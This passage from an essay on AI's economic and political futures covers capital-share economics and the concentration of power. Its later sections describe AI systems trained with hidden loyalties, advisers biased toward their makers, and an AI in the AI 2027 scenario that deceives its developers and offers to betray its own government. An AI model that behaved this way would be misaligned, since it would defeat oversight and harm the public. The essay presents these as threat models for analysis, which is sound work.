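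| A few people rule and pay the rest | At most the payments, while a government backs them | Enslaved god with generous keepers; Licensed Utopia | Rentism with a guaranteed income |
| Many private owners with very unequal wealth | Their own property, while courts work | Libertarian utopia | Futurama; The Agent Economy |
| Wide ownership with enforceable control | Their income, and who runs the machines | Enslaved god with everyone as its keeper | Egalitarian utopia; communism; socialism |
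| No superintelligence, and people still work | Wages and votes, as today | None | AI-Fizzle; A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem; reversion |

Some of these placements are debatable. Futurama is listed with the private owners, although Aaronson and Barak don't specify who owns the AI, because they recommend antitrust and open-science rules to stop a few corporations or governments from gaining too much power. In the libertarian utopia, many of the owners are AIs, and the scenario would belong in the first row if those AIs stopped respecting people's property. Licensed Utopia could arguably go a row or two lower, since governments there can restrain the companies.

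Five futures don't fit the distinction between shared wealth and concentrated control. Self-destruction and Hot War are catastrophes. Unstable Pause and Multipolar World are standoffs between governments, and neither determines how income is divided. The gatekeeper could exist alongside almost any division of wealth among people.

The last row is narrower than "no superintelligence" because a world without superintelligence could still have no jobs. Borretti divides worlds without superintelligence by whether ordinary AI automates nearly all work, calling the result "Enduring Complementarity" if it doesn't and a "Permanent Underclass" if it does.

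In the row for wide ownership, the only entry with superintelligence is a version of the enslaved god. Licensed Utopia comes closest to being a second such entry, because the treaty countries review the limit on AI capability every year and can raise it with a supermajority. The EU proposes keeping the most advanced models in secure public facilities and giving companies only remote access. The companies object that this would stall innovation, and the negotiations are still going on when the story ends. A commons would start in the same row, although its rules might differ enough to need a separate one.

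### Degrees and stages

One could object that these outcomes are only points on a continuum. Frase says that abundance and equality are scales with many points in between. Szetela, reviewing Frase's later book *Four futures* (2016), reports that Frase expects the future to combine all four.

The objection is right about income. A zookeeper that feeds people gives them more than nothing, and there is no natural line between a founder who keeps all the profit and one who sends each household $10 a year. Control has clearer thresholds, since shareholders can dismiss a chief executive with 50.1 per cent of the votes but not with 49.9 per cent. Even so, in Silicon Blackmail elections and courts still work but governments are afraid to use their powers, and the companies don't take over on any single day. I'd be surprised if a real world fitted neatly into one row.

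The outcomes could also be stages in a sequence. Aaronson and Barak say humanity could move from one of their worlds to another, and Bostrom thought a multipolar world might later turn into a singleton. But some moves are much harder to undo than others. For example, citizens who vote to hand power to an AI may never get it back.

Frase describes a sequence in which the rich first buy off the people they no longer need. The payments encourage further demands, so the rich retreat behind walls and drones, and eventually they may decide that killing the poor is safer than guarding against them. The last step is the weakest, because the poor would have to be dangerous enough to be worth killing but too weak to prevent it. Owners with loyal robot guards would have little to fear from a crowd, and if goods were cheap, they could easily afford to keep paying the poor. Frase's argument is stronger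 where resources are scarce, because every payment then gives away something the rich want.

A quieter change seems at least as plausible, and a family could live through it without losing any income. Suppose the family starts in something like The Agent Economy, with $60,000 a year from a job and a few shares, under a government that can still regulate the AI companies. The companies then learn that they can get laws changed by threatening to withdraw their services. When the family's job disappears along with millions of others, the companies agree to fund a basic income that replaces the lost wages, but they set the terms, and the few people who control them now rule everyone else.

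The executives still compete with one another, and those who follow their AI's advice do better than those who overrule it. In Take-off, people who thought they could outsmart the systems start approving whatever the systems recommend after about a year, because the AI is nearly always right. The family still gets its $60,000, but an AI now decides whether to send it. Early on, a government could have reversed the drift by building its own AI services or switching to models that anyone can download, but by this point it would have to ask the AI for help.

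## If private property survives, who ends up with the wealth?

In some of the seven outcomes, private property survives. Courts still work, and nobody seizes the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and the research group Epoch, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that if this holds once machines can replace workers, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at that point, or to their heirs. They think only a heavy worldwide tax on capital could prevent this.

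Trammell and Patel's title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, a 2013 book by the French economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it, because the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

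### Hammers and hands

Workers and machines have mostly been complements, which means that having more of one makes the other more useful. As the rich invested more, they therefore pushed down their own returns. For example, a carpenter with two hands gets little out of a third hammer. If rich families keep buying hammers, each hammer earns less, while carpenters' wages rise because they become scarce relative to hammers.

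Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. The capital share in rich countries has also stayed between roughly 20 and 40 per cent for a very long time, which would be an odd coincidence if machines had been able to replace workers all along. Piketty's contrary evidence came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarcer and its share dipped, but heavy regulation of capital in those years could explain the dip.

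Economists measure how easily machines replace workers with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 2 per cent more machines per worker, σ is 2. A standard formula for an economy in which σ never changes is:

Y = (aKᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight capital has. If each machine earns what one more machine would add to output, the share of income that goes to capital's owners is:

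Capital share = aKᵖ / (aKᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ)

The ratio of the owners' income to total wages is a/(1 − a) × (K/L)ᵖ. If σ is above 1, p is positive, so the ratio grows without limit as machines per worker increase, and the capital share approaches 1. If σ is below 1, p is negative, so the ratio shrinks and the capital share approaches 0. If σ is exactly 1, p is zero and the share stays at a.

Suppose an economy produces $100,000 per worker, of which $60,000 is wages, and the number of machines per worker then grows 100-fold.

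| | At the start | Afterwards, if σ = 0.5 | Afterwards, if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | $100,000 | $165,600 | $2,116,000 |
| Wage | $60,000 | $164,500 | $276,000 |
| Owners' income per worker | $40,000 | $1,100 | $1,840,000 |
| Capital share | 40% | 0.7% | 87% |

With a hundred times as many machines, the owners earn less than 3 per cent of their former income when σ is 0.5, and 46 times their former income when σ is 2. Wages rise in both cases. They rise more when σ is 2, even though the labour share falls from 60 to 13 per cent, so predictions of higher wages and of a collapsing labour share may both be right.

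Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robots to push σ above 1. They use "full automation" to mean that machines are plentiful and can make every product or a close substitute for it. They don't assume that every job disappears.

### Two families

When the capital share is high, it matters a great deal who owns the capital. Consider two families who live entirely on investments that earn 10 per cent a year. One has $10 million and the other has $100,000. The richer family saves 80 per cent of its return, so its wealth grows by 8 per cent a year. The poorer family saves 20 per cent, so its wealth grows by 2 per cent. After 50 years they have about $469 million and $269,000. The ratio of their wealth has grown about 17-fold, since (1.08/1.02)⁵⁰ is roughly 17.4.

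The poorer family can hardly save more, because it starts out living on $8,000 a year. After 50 years it can spend about $21,500 a year, but by then the richer family is spending $9.4 million a year. In the past, the poorer family would also have earned a wage, which would have risen as the richer family's savings paid for more machines.

If both families saved the same fraction, the ratio would stay at 100 to 1 forever. Scott Alexander considered this case in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He pointed out that large families break up fortunes, since four children get a quarter each and sixteen grandchildren a sixteenth. But he doubted this would help much, because some rich families would divide their money and others would not.

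Unequal returns widen the gap further. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. If the richer family earned 12 per cent instead of 10, the ratio would grow 36-fold in 50 years.

The example assumes that one family keeps saving 80 per cent for half a century. Real heirs often don't, and those who do may pick the wrong investments. On his podcast in June 2026, Patel suggested that the Rockefellers' descendants don't own everything partly because nobody could buy a slice of the whole economy before index funds existed. An AI adviser could solve the investment problem for any heir who listened to it. Trusts could stop heirs from spending the money quickly, and Trammell and Patel expect rich families to use such trusts more. A family that did squander its fortune could never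 earn it back by working.

### Who would start ahead

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel calculate that if everyone's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income figure to about 0.75. South Africa's 0.63 in 2014 is the highest any country has recorded.

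However, people do not own the same mix of assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Housing makes up about 50 per cent of the poorer half's wealth, and an ordinary house does not help build robots or run data centres. Much of a house's value comes from being near other people, and so near jobs. Land itself is often cheap. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Company shares would gain far more from automation, but the richest 1 per cent of households hold 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent.

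Ordinary savers also can't easily buy into private companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent in 2025, and Trammell and Patel think it could keep rising, because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. By June 2026 Trammell was less worried, because he expected AI to make it cheaper for companies to list their shares and thought OpenAI and Anthropic would both do so before long. Even so, much of a company's growth can come before it lists, and ordinary savers miss those gains.

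Young people and poor countries have usually caught up by working. A 25-year-old with no savings can earn a wage and invest part of it. After full automation, she would depend on what her parents gave her, and if people lived much longer, she might wait a very long time for it. In his essay, Alexander imagines an extreme case in which investments grow 1,000-fold in the first year after superintelligence arrives. Anyone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million by the second year, and people born later might never catch up.

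Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, because they had plenty of workers who became much more productive with imported equipment and know-how. If robots do the work, companies have no particular reason to move factories to where the workers are. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to depend roughly on how much capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but income from natural resources is only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of the deposits in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

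### Could the capital share stop short of 100 per cent?

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may well raise the capital share, but in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) he disputes that the share would reach 100 per cent. He argues that a σ above 1 isn't enough, because people must also keep adding machines for ever, and they will stop when the next machine is no longer profitable.

Albrecht supposes that savers want a return of 3 to 5 per cent a year for waiting, after recovering whatever value the machine loses. Rapid progress makes AI a better substitute for workers, but it also makes last year's hardware obsolete. If a $100,000 robot loses 30 per cent of its value in a year, it has to earn about $33,000 that year to be worth building, and the billionth robot would have to earn the same. If returns dropped below this level, capital's share of income might settle at 70 or 80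 per cent.

Robots that build robots could earn returns above that hurdle for a long time. A robot that makes one copy of itself a year earns about 100 per cent a year, as long as the price of robots doesn't fall. Land, energy or materials would eventually run short, but their owners would then collect the income. Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), find that such shortages can make the fall in wages worse.

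The richer family could still pull ahead with a stable capital share. Even if the total number of machines stopped growing, patient families could keep buying them from impatient ones. Albrecht uses the capital share to measure inequality for simplicity, and says he would like to drop that assumption.

Korinek and Suh give another account of how labour income could end. They rank the tasks people do by complexity and assume that machines automate the simplest first. If there is a limit to how complex these tasks can be, machines can do all of them within a finite time and wages collapse, however much people save. This takes 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another, the ends of the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave for AGI in 2023. If enough harder tasks always remain, wages can rise for ever. But wages can also fall long before machines have taken every task, if automation moves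 faster than people can build new equipment and displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and concludes that people would earn the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If the computing power needed to do a translator's work for a year were worth $20,000 in other uses, the translator could earn about $20,000. As computing power expanded, the economy would keep growing while her wage stayed tied to that amount, so labour's share of income would approach zero.

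Restrepo's result also corrects Albrecht's claim that labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it. In the formula above, a worker whom a machine could replace perfectly still adds to output and can earn what the machine would cost. That might be a comfortable income or a few cents an hour, depending on how much computing the job takes. Many people might even keep their present occupations. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that much of today's work "may never be automated", because growth doesn't depend on it and the computing power would be needed for more important work.

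### Paying for a person

Some services lose part of their value if a machine provides them. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied to Trammell and Patel in *AI and the Human Condition* that people will always want other people, as artists, podcasters and above all lovers, and that this will create work. He also asked whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone can have everything. But everyone could have everything only if the owners chose to share or were made to.

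Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, made the case for human work in more detail in 2026. In *What will be scarce?*, he describes a "relational sector" of jobs such as nursing, teaching, therapy and hospitality, where customers care that a person is involved. As automation makes goods cheaper, he expects people to spend much of the money they save on this sector. Something similar happened when farms mechanised. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now, as workers moved to factories and then to services.

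Imas also has experimental evidence. When people bid for art prints, they paid 44 per cent more for a human-made print if it was the only copy, but only 21 per cent more for an AI-generated one. His everyday example is Starbucks, which tried to automate more of its work and then went back to hiring more baristas. He claims that the labour share will remain substantial, not that it will hold steady.

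Trammell takes the same possibility seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines a person whose satisfaction depends on machine-made goods K and human services L:

Satisfaction = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

In one model, machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. But people tire of machine-made goods as they get more of them, so the price falls. If the quantity of human services stays at 1 unit, they get about 9 per cent of spending when there is 1 unit of machine-made goods, 52 per cent when there are 5, and 99 per cent when there are 10. A mild taste for human services could therefore, in principle, push the labour share almost to 100 per cent.

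Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people buy cars and smartphones, and singers still get a tiny share of spending. He also cites Coca-Cola's original drink, whose share of American soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent as new drinks appeared, even though none of them is exactly like it. A superintelligence could presumably invent new products much faster than soda companies do.

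Time also limits demand for human performers. Watching a play with human actors takes an evening, and if machines offer something far more enjoyable, many people might not go even if the ticket were free.

Imas replied on Patel's podcast that singers and ballerinas are the wrong comparison. Machines might do a doctor's paperwork and even the diagnosis, while patients still paid for a person to explain the results and comfort them. By his count, education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. That figure makes his case much stronger than one about performers, but it doesn't show how many of those jobs depend on customers wanting a human. Many exist because no machine can yet change a bandage or keep order in a classroom. Imas says that economists lack the data, and wants surveys of how much more people would pay to keep a person in each job.

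Rich households devote a larger share of their spending to labour-intensive services, according to research by the economist Joachim Hubmer that both Trammell and Imas cite. But Hubmer also found that the American labour share fell as the country got richer, because new technology kept creating uses for capital. Trammell expects that to continue and Imas accepts that it might, but they disagree about how far the labour share would fall.

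How much the rich save could matter more than what they buy. After 50 years, the richer family in the example earns about $47 million a year, spends $9.4 million and reinvests the rest in machines that other machines build. Even if it spent all $9.4 million on human cooks, tutors and musicians, workers would get only 20 per cent of its income. Trammell argued in June that people who never tire of accumulating will save the most and eventually own most of the wealth, so the economy will produce what they want. Imas answered that tycoons usually end up buying things or giving their money away, and that returns would fall if everyone else had enough. He conceded that if wealth were concentrated enough, a few exceptions might be sufficient to produce the outcome Trammell described.

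### Taxing capital everywhere

Trammell and Patel recommend what Piketty recommended, a steep worldwide tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes. A tax on consumption could even out what people spend, but they also want to spread ownership and the power that comes with it. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. People would have spent about half of what they leave behind if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital do.

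The tax would have to apply nearly everywhere, because capital would be easier to move than it is now. Suppose a company owns equal amounts of equipment in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the company reinvests all its profits in the other country, it will have twice as much equipment there as in the first after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, or within a year at a 100 per cent return. Robot factories could also operate in places with no skilled workers, or even at sea or in space, beyond any country's taxes.

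Large countries can put pressure on tax havens today partly because havens have few workers and therefore small economies. Trammell and Patel warn that if a haven attracted enough robots, it could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. They hope AI will help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, but they call this hope "tenuous".

Albrecht argues that the tax could hurt workers even if every country joined. Suppose savers insist on 4 per cent after tax, and governments take half of all returns. Machines must then earn 8 per cent before tax, so nobody builds the ones that would have earned 5 or 6. Workers with fewer machines produce less, so their wages fall. Wages fall further when capital's share of income is larger. If capital gets 80 per cent of income, a 1 per cent rise in the cost of using machines lowers wages by about 4 per cent, compared with about two-thirds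 of a per cent if capital gets 40. Giving workers the revenue wouldn't leave them better off, because in Albrecht's model they lose at least as much in wages as the tax raises.

His argument works while machines still need workers, because building fewer machines then raises what each one earns. It fails in the world that Trammell and Patel describe. If robots can do everything, and each earns a 20 per cent return however many there are, a 50 per cent tax on that return leaves the owner with 10 per cent. That is still more than the 4 per cent savers insist on, so owners keep building robots. They also bear the tax themselves, because hardly any wages are left to absorb it, and the economy grows more slowly because they have less to reinvest. A heavy capital tax could therefore be a mistake during the transition and sensible afterwards, and governments would have to judge when the transition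 was over.

The tax rate needed depends on the purpose of the tax. In the table's economy with σ = 2, a 5 per cent tax on the owners' income would raise $92,000 per worker. To keep the ratio between the two families from rising above 100 to 1, the tax would have to take three-quarters of the richer family's return every year, assuming that family still saved 80 per cent of whatever it had left.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would accept the small tax. He writes in *Dos Capital* that he would happily live in a world where he had a thousand times his present wealth and other people owned galaxies. But Patel thinks inequality on that scale is hard to justify in itself. Mowshowitz does worry that great wealth buys political power, and a generous payment to everyone else isn't enough for anyone who shares that worry.

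### Would the owners still be human?

Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he thinks several of the unstated ones are absurd. By his account, they assume that people will remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions while surrounded by much smarter AIs. They also assume that some government can still collect taxes and that everyone will keep respecting property claims, even to whole galaxies.

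The savings example shows why the first assumption matters. If the law let an AI own property, and it reinvested its entire 10 per cent return, then even without theft or breach of contract its wealth would grow two and a half times as much over 50 years as that of the family that saved 80 per cent.

Thompson also finds it strange to imagine machines that can do everything but still obey people and the property laws of 2025. He thinks it is more realistic that people will lose control of AI. If AI did produce abundance under human control, he would expect ideas about property to change a great deal. Alexander thinks voters might well bring about this change, since they could be much less patient with immortal, unemployed billionaires than they are with today's entrepreneurs.

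Trammell and Patel only explore what follows if Piketty's model applies to an automated economy, so these objections don't refute their reasoning, but they matter to anyone who wants to act on it. The essay advises people who want a meaningful share of future wealth to accumulate capital as early as possible and get a stake in private AI firms. A family that invests $10,000 this way could gain enormously if returns are high and courts still enforce small shareholders' claims, but its shares could be worth nothing if whoever controls the machines can ignore the courts.

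## Could a small group take control, and could it keep it?

A court can protect small shareholders only if police officers and, in the last resort, soldiers carry out its orders. Anyone who wants to overrule the courts needs their cooperation too. In August 1991, the Soviet officials who detained President Mikhail Gorbachev gave up after three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation. A few people could then seize wealth and power far faster than ordinary saving would concentrate them.

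Hadshar makes a broader case in *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing which problems to work on. Both works are mainly about AI that does what its controllers want, so the danger comes from the people who control it.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. A president who wanted to ignore an election result would need officers, clerks and prosecutors to cooperate, and any of them could stall or call a journalist. If AI could do their jobs, the president could replace the reluctant ones with it.

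A smaller group can also keep a secret more easily. Suppose each member of a plot has a 5 per cent chance of giving it away, independently of the others. A plot by ten people would have about a 60 per cent chance of staying secret, compared with less than 1 per cent for a plot by 100.

Someone who controlled every government computer would still face armed soldiers, so a fully automated coup would need drones or robots that can fight. 80,000 Hours hopes that armed forces will be cautious about these weapons, but worries that rivalry between great powers could make them hurry. The force might not have to be large, since a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the other troops to stay in barracks.

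Those plotters still needed the rest of the army to stand aside, and mature democracies have almost never had a coup. The risk from this route therefore depends heavily on how much and how quickly a country automates its fighting power. While human soldiers hold most of the weapons, a leader with a loyal drone force has a dangerous advantage but could still lose.

### Making the machines loyal to one person

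The easiest way to get a loyal AI army is to ask for one openly. Developers could train military systems to obey the head of state, who is commander-in-chief in many countries, without training them to refuse illegal orders. The head of state would then need no conspiracy, because the systems would follow even illegal orders.

A company executive has no such claim and would have to act in secret. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers AI systems with hidden loyalties. These systems appear to serve the public but work for whoever tampered with their training. Since AI systems increasingly help build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on to later models. A government could then buy its military AI from a company whose current staff knew nothing about the hidden loyalty.

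A small group trying to take control with AI would need to be very good at controlling the AI itself. If they can't reliably make a system honest, they can't be sure it is loyal to them, and it might keep control of any army they give it. 80,000 Hours notes that worries about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, could deter would-be dictators. Developers who can make an AI loyal to a person can probably also make it loyal to the law, and independent auditors can search for hidden loyalties before a government deploys it. These defences are fairly inexpensive, but they would often restrain the same people who are best placed to install them.

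### Having the best AI to oneself

A superintelligent adviser gives its owner much more power if nobody else has one. The leading companies already use some models internally without releasing them. If AI automated AI research and one company pulled ahead, its executives could have far better strategic advice, hacking ability and weapons design than the government that regulates them. As AI replaced the company's researchers, fewer people would know what the newest model could do.

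The leaders might also influence the advice everyone else receives. A legislator who asks an AI whether to block a merger could get an answer that subtly favours the company that built the AI, either because the company deliberately trained it that way or because nobody checked it for bias. 80,000 Hours considers this the least studied part of the argument and acknowledges that people's defences against persuasion may already be quite good. Competing advisers would also help, unless they all came from companies that wanted the merger.

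A monopoly on AI might even let its owner outgrow the rest of the world without a coup. No company now earns as much as 1 per cent of world income. Suppose one reached 1 per cent and then doubled its income every year, while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent. It would earn half of the world's income after about seven years and 99 per cent after about fourteen. The company would have to keep its monopoly, and it would need other people's land, metals and electricity until it could supply its own. Governments would have several years to tax it, break it up or copy its technology. Outgrowing the world is therefore more plausible if the company's income doubles within weeks, or if it has already captured its government.

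Even after a successful coup, a small group would be far from controlling the world. No institution today, including the US government, makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized one would still have to deal with other nuclear powers. However, controlling a large country's AI industry would give the group a good starting point for expanding its power.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

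*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known story about such a group, follows a fictional American firm, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its research and starts deceiving it. A whistleblower tells the press. The government, worried about both the AI and OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to restrain the company. In one ending, the company races on and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down, and researchers shut down the deceptive AI and build a superintelligence that follows human orders.

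The successful ending concentrates power at almost every step. To protect OpenBrain's lead over China, the president uses emergency powers to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The heads of the other companies join the committee, which now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. All members must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals and whom it obeys.

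Some committee members fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back partly out of conscience and partly because their allies or the AI might betray them. They also agree that all members can read each other's conversations with the AI, which makes it hard to get help with a plot. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties equal access to the AI because some members believe in fair elections and others fear a whistleblower. The opposition candidate says Congress should control the AI. The vice-president argues that Congress is too slow and wins the election.

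Almost everyone benefits materially. By 2029, basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries, and new medicines arrive constantly. People who owned the right AI shares become far richer than everyone else, and billionaires become trillionaires. Income is therefore widely shared, but ownership is very unequal. The ten to twenty people who control the machines have more power than even the trillionaires.

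The public also knows little about a deal made on its behalf. China's superintelligence secretly doesn't care about China, and it offers to betray its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The American AI reports the offer accurately to the White House, while Chinese leaders hear only about a peace treaty. Both countries then switch to chips that can run only a jointly designed AI, whose highest priority is to enforce the secret agreement. In 2030 a bloodless coup assisted by drones topples the Chinese government, and a world government forms that is called the United Nations but controlled by the United States.

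AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee keeps its power. Members who oppose a takeover could alert Congress, and a divided committee could not turn all the AIs against Congress. Control might then pass to Congress and perhaps back to the public. But the ambitious members could purge the others first, using a superintelligence to find the plan least likely to fail. Some might fear that a more open government would use AI to uncover their old crimes. According to the scenario, the members would probably have resolved the struggle among themselves in 2028, before outsiders noticed it. A shorter summary on the AI 2027 website is less ambiguous and calls this part of the ending a "committee takeover".

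The team presents this as a forecast and says it is optimistic about alignment. The merger is the least politically plausible step, because five rich companies and their investors give up their projects in exchange for concessions and a say in decisions. An emergency might make that possible, but it would also give Congress an obvious opportunity to set conditions. The committee's origin is easier to believe. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. In the story, humanity ends up dependent on the committee that saved it from one company's AI.

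### How control could become permanent

Dictatorships have usually ended through the dictator's death, a revolt, a split in the ruling circle or defeat by another country. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to survive all of these threats for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This is a much weaker claim than saying it will happen.

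The regime would first have to preserve its goals. Digital information can last almost indefinitely if machines keep several copies and correct any that differ. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of losing the right value is about three in a trillion, and more copies would reduce it further.

The meaning of a text can change even when its words don't. American judges have read the same constitutional clauses very differently over two centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest preserving a mind as well as a text. A regime could store an AI that understands its founder's values in detail, or even a digital copy of the founder's brain, and restart the original whenever a new question came up or later versions seemed to be drifting. This would probably stop gradual drift, but it would not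 correct a mistake in the original. A founder who had misdescribed their own wishes might lock in something they would have hated, without making the rest of the population any freer.

The regime would then need to enforce those goals. AI guards don't grow tired or sympathise with protesters, and if machines do all the work, a general strike doesn't hurt the rulers. Copies of the AI could inspect one another for faults, but they could all have the same hidden fault, much as one software bug can disable every computer that runs the program. A careful regime would therefore use several different designs, though this would bring back a little of the disagreement it wanted to avoid.

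Ruling through an AI would also avoid a succession crisis, because an AI doesn't have to die. A human ruler would no longer need an heir, who might face challengers or have different goals. This helps a lone dictator more than a committee. Fifteen people who never die could still come into conflict, and they would have to decide whose values to preserve. The most dangerous moment for the regime could come before the lock-in, while its members still need one another and know that whoever loses a power struggle may never get another chance.

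Finally, it would have to deal with foreign rivals, unless it already ruled the whole world. Even a country with a perfectly stable government can lose a war. Worldwide lock-in therefore needs either one dominant power or a binding agreement among all the powers, such as the treaty enforced by chips in *AI 2027*.

A permanent regime might treat people well. 80,000 Hours points out that leaders who can never lose power have no practical reason to torture dissidents or censor the press. They could still become cruel or fanatical, and the people most willing to seize power may be more likely than average to turn out that way. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in less than four years before a foreign army drove them out, but there would be no foreign army to remove a regime that controlled the whole world.

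### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. It used a three-round Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's answers and then revise their own. The experts rated how severe the risks in their own areas would be over the following five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

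"Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" scored 3.47 without new precautions, just below the three highest risks at 3.49. On average, the experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 (95 per cent confidence interval about 12 to 25 per cent). With precautions, their average estimate fell to 11 per cent, a smaller proportional drop than for competition between developers, which fell from about 17 to 7 per cent. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits, which makes the trend hard to reverse by technical means.

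When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 per cent included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks came up more often, at 26.8 per cent.

The 18 per cent is for a category that combines concentrated power with unequal benefits, so it is not the probability of a permanent dictatorship. An expert could have been thinking mainly about monopoly profits. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a worldwide collapse of democracy or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than 5 per cent of Anthropic's stock-market value in early December 2026. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally severe and that experts may have had different policies in mind as "pragmatic" precautions. Forecasting tournaments with far stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent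 by 2030. The study is therefore better evidence that specialists take concentrated power as seriously as weapons than it is of how likely they think a takeover is.

### Rivals close behind

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. The real leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closer together. Each has strong reasons to expose or obstruct a takeover attempt by another, as do the governments of the US, China and other countries. 80,000 Hours considers this opposition one of the best reasons for optimism, since most powerful people would lose out if a single group took control.

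Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit a leader's advantage further. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best open model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. For cybersecurity, which matters more in a struggle for power, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in October. Neither figure includes the stronger models that companies have not released.

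In the August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that safety depends on this balance. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hackers and businesses. He also argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent towards everyone, because people want incompatible things. Meta therefore promises billions of people a personal AI agent that pursues their goals rather than the company's.

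Zuckerberg's best example is lawyers, because a second lawyer can answer the first. Biological weapons are different, because if everyone could design a dangerous virus, having your own would not protect you from someone else's. Meta suggests controlling the physical materials, speeding up the approval of treatments, and changing policy if harmful cases emerge, but by then it may be too late to contain something that spreads. Wide access also puts weapons within reach of people who have no interest in a balance of power. 80,000 Hours accepts that a world with only one developer would have less of this danger and less pressure to cut corners on safety. It suggests a compromise in which developers share safe capabilities with everyone and dangerous ones with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors.

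A person can also have a personal agent without controlling it. If the agent runs in Meta's data centres, the company can change it, raise its price or withdraw it. Zuckerberg says it would be a mistake for him alone to decide how superintelligence is deployed, and Meta has given its independent directors power over the safety criteria for new models. But he acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company. A user who downloads an open model has more control over it, but someone with a million times as many chips can run a million times as many copies.

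Meta's most important concession in the essay is that an AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined with only a fraction of the world's compute. With 1 per cent of the compute, such an AI could do as much as all the world's compute could at the old efficiency, slightly more than everyone else could do with the remaining 99 per cent.

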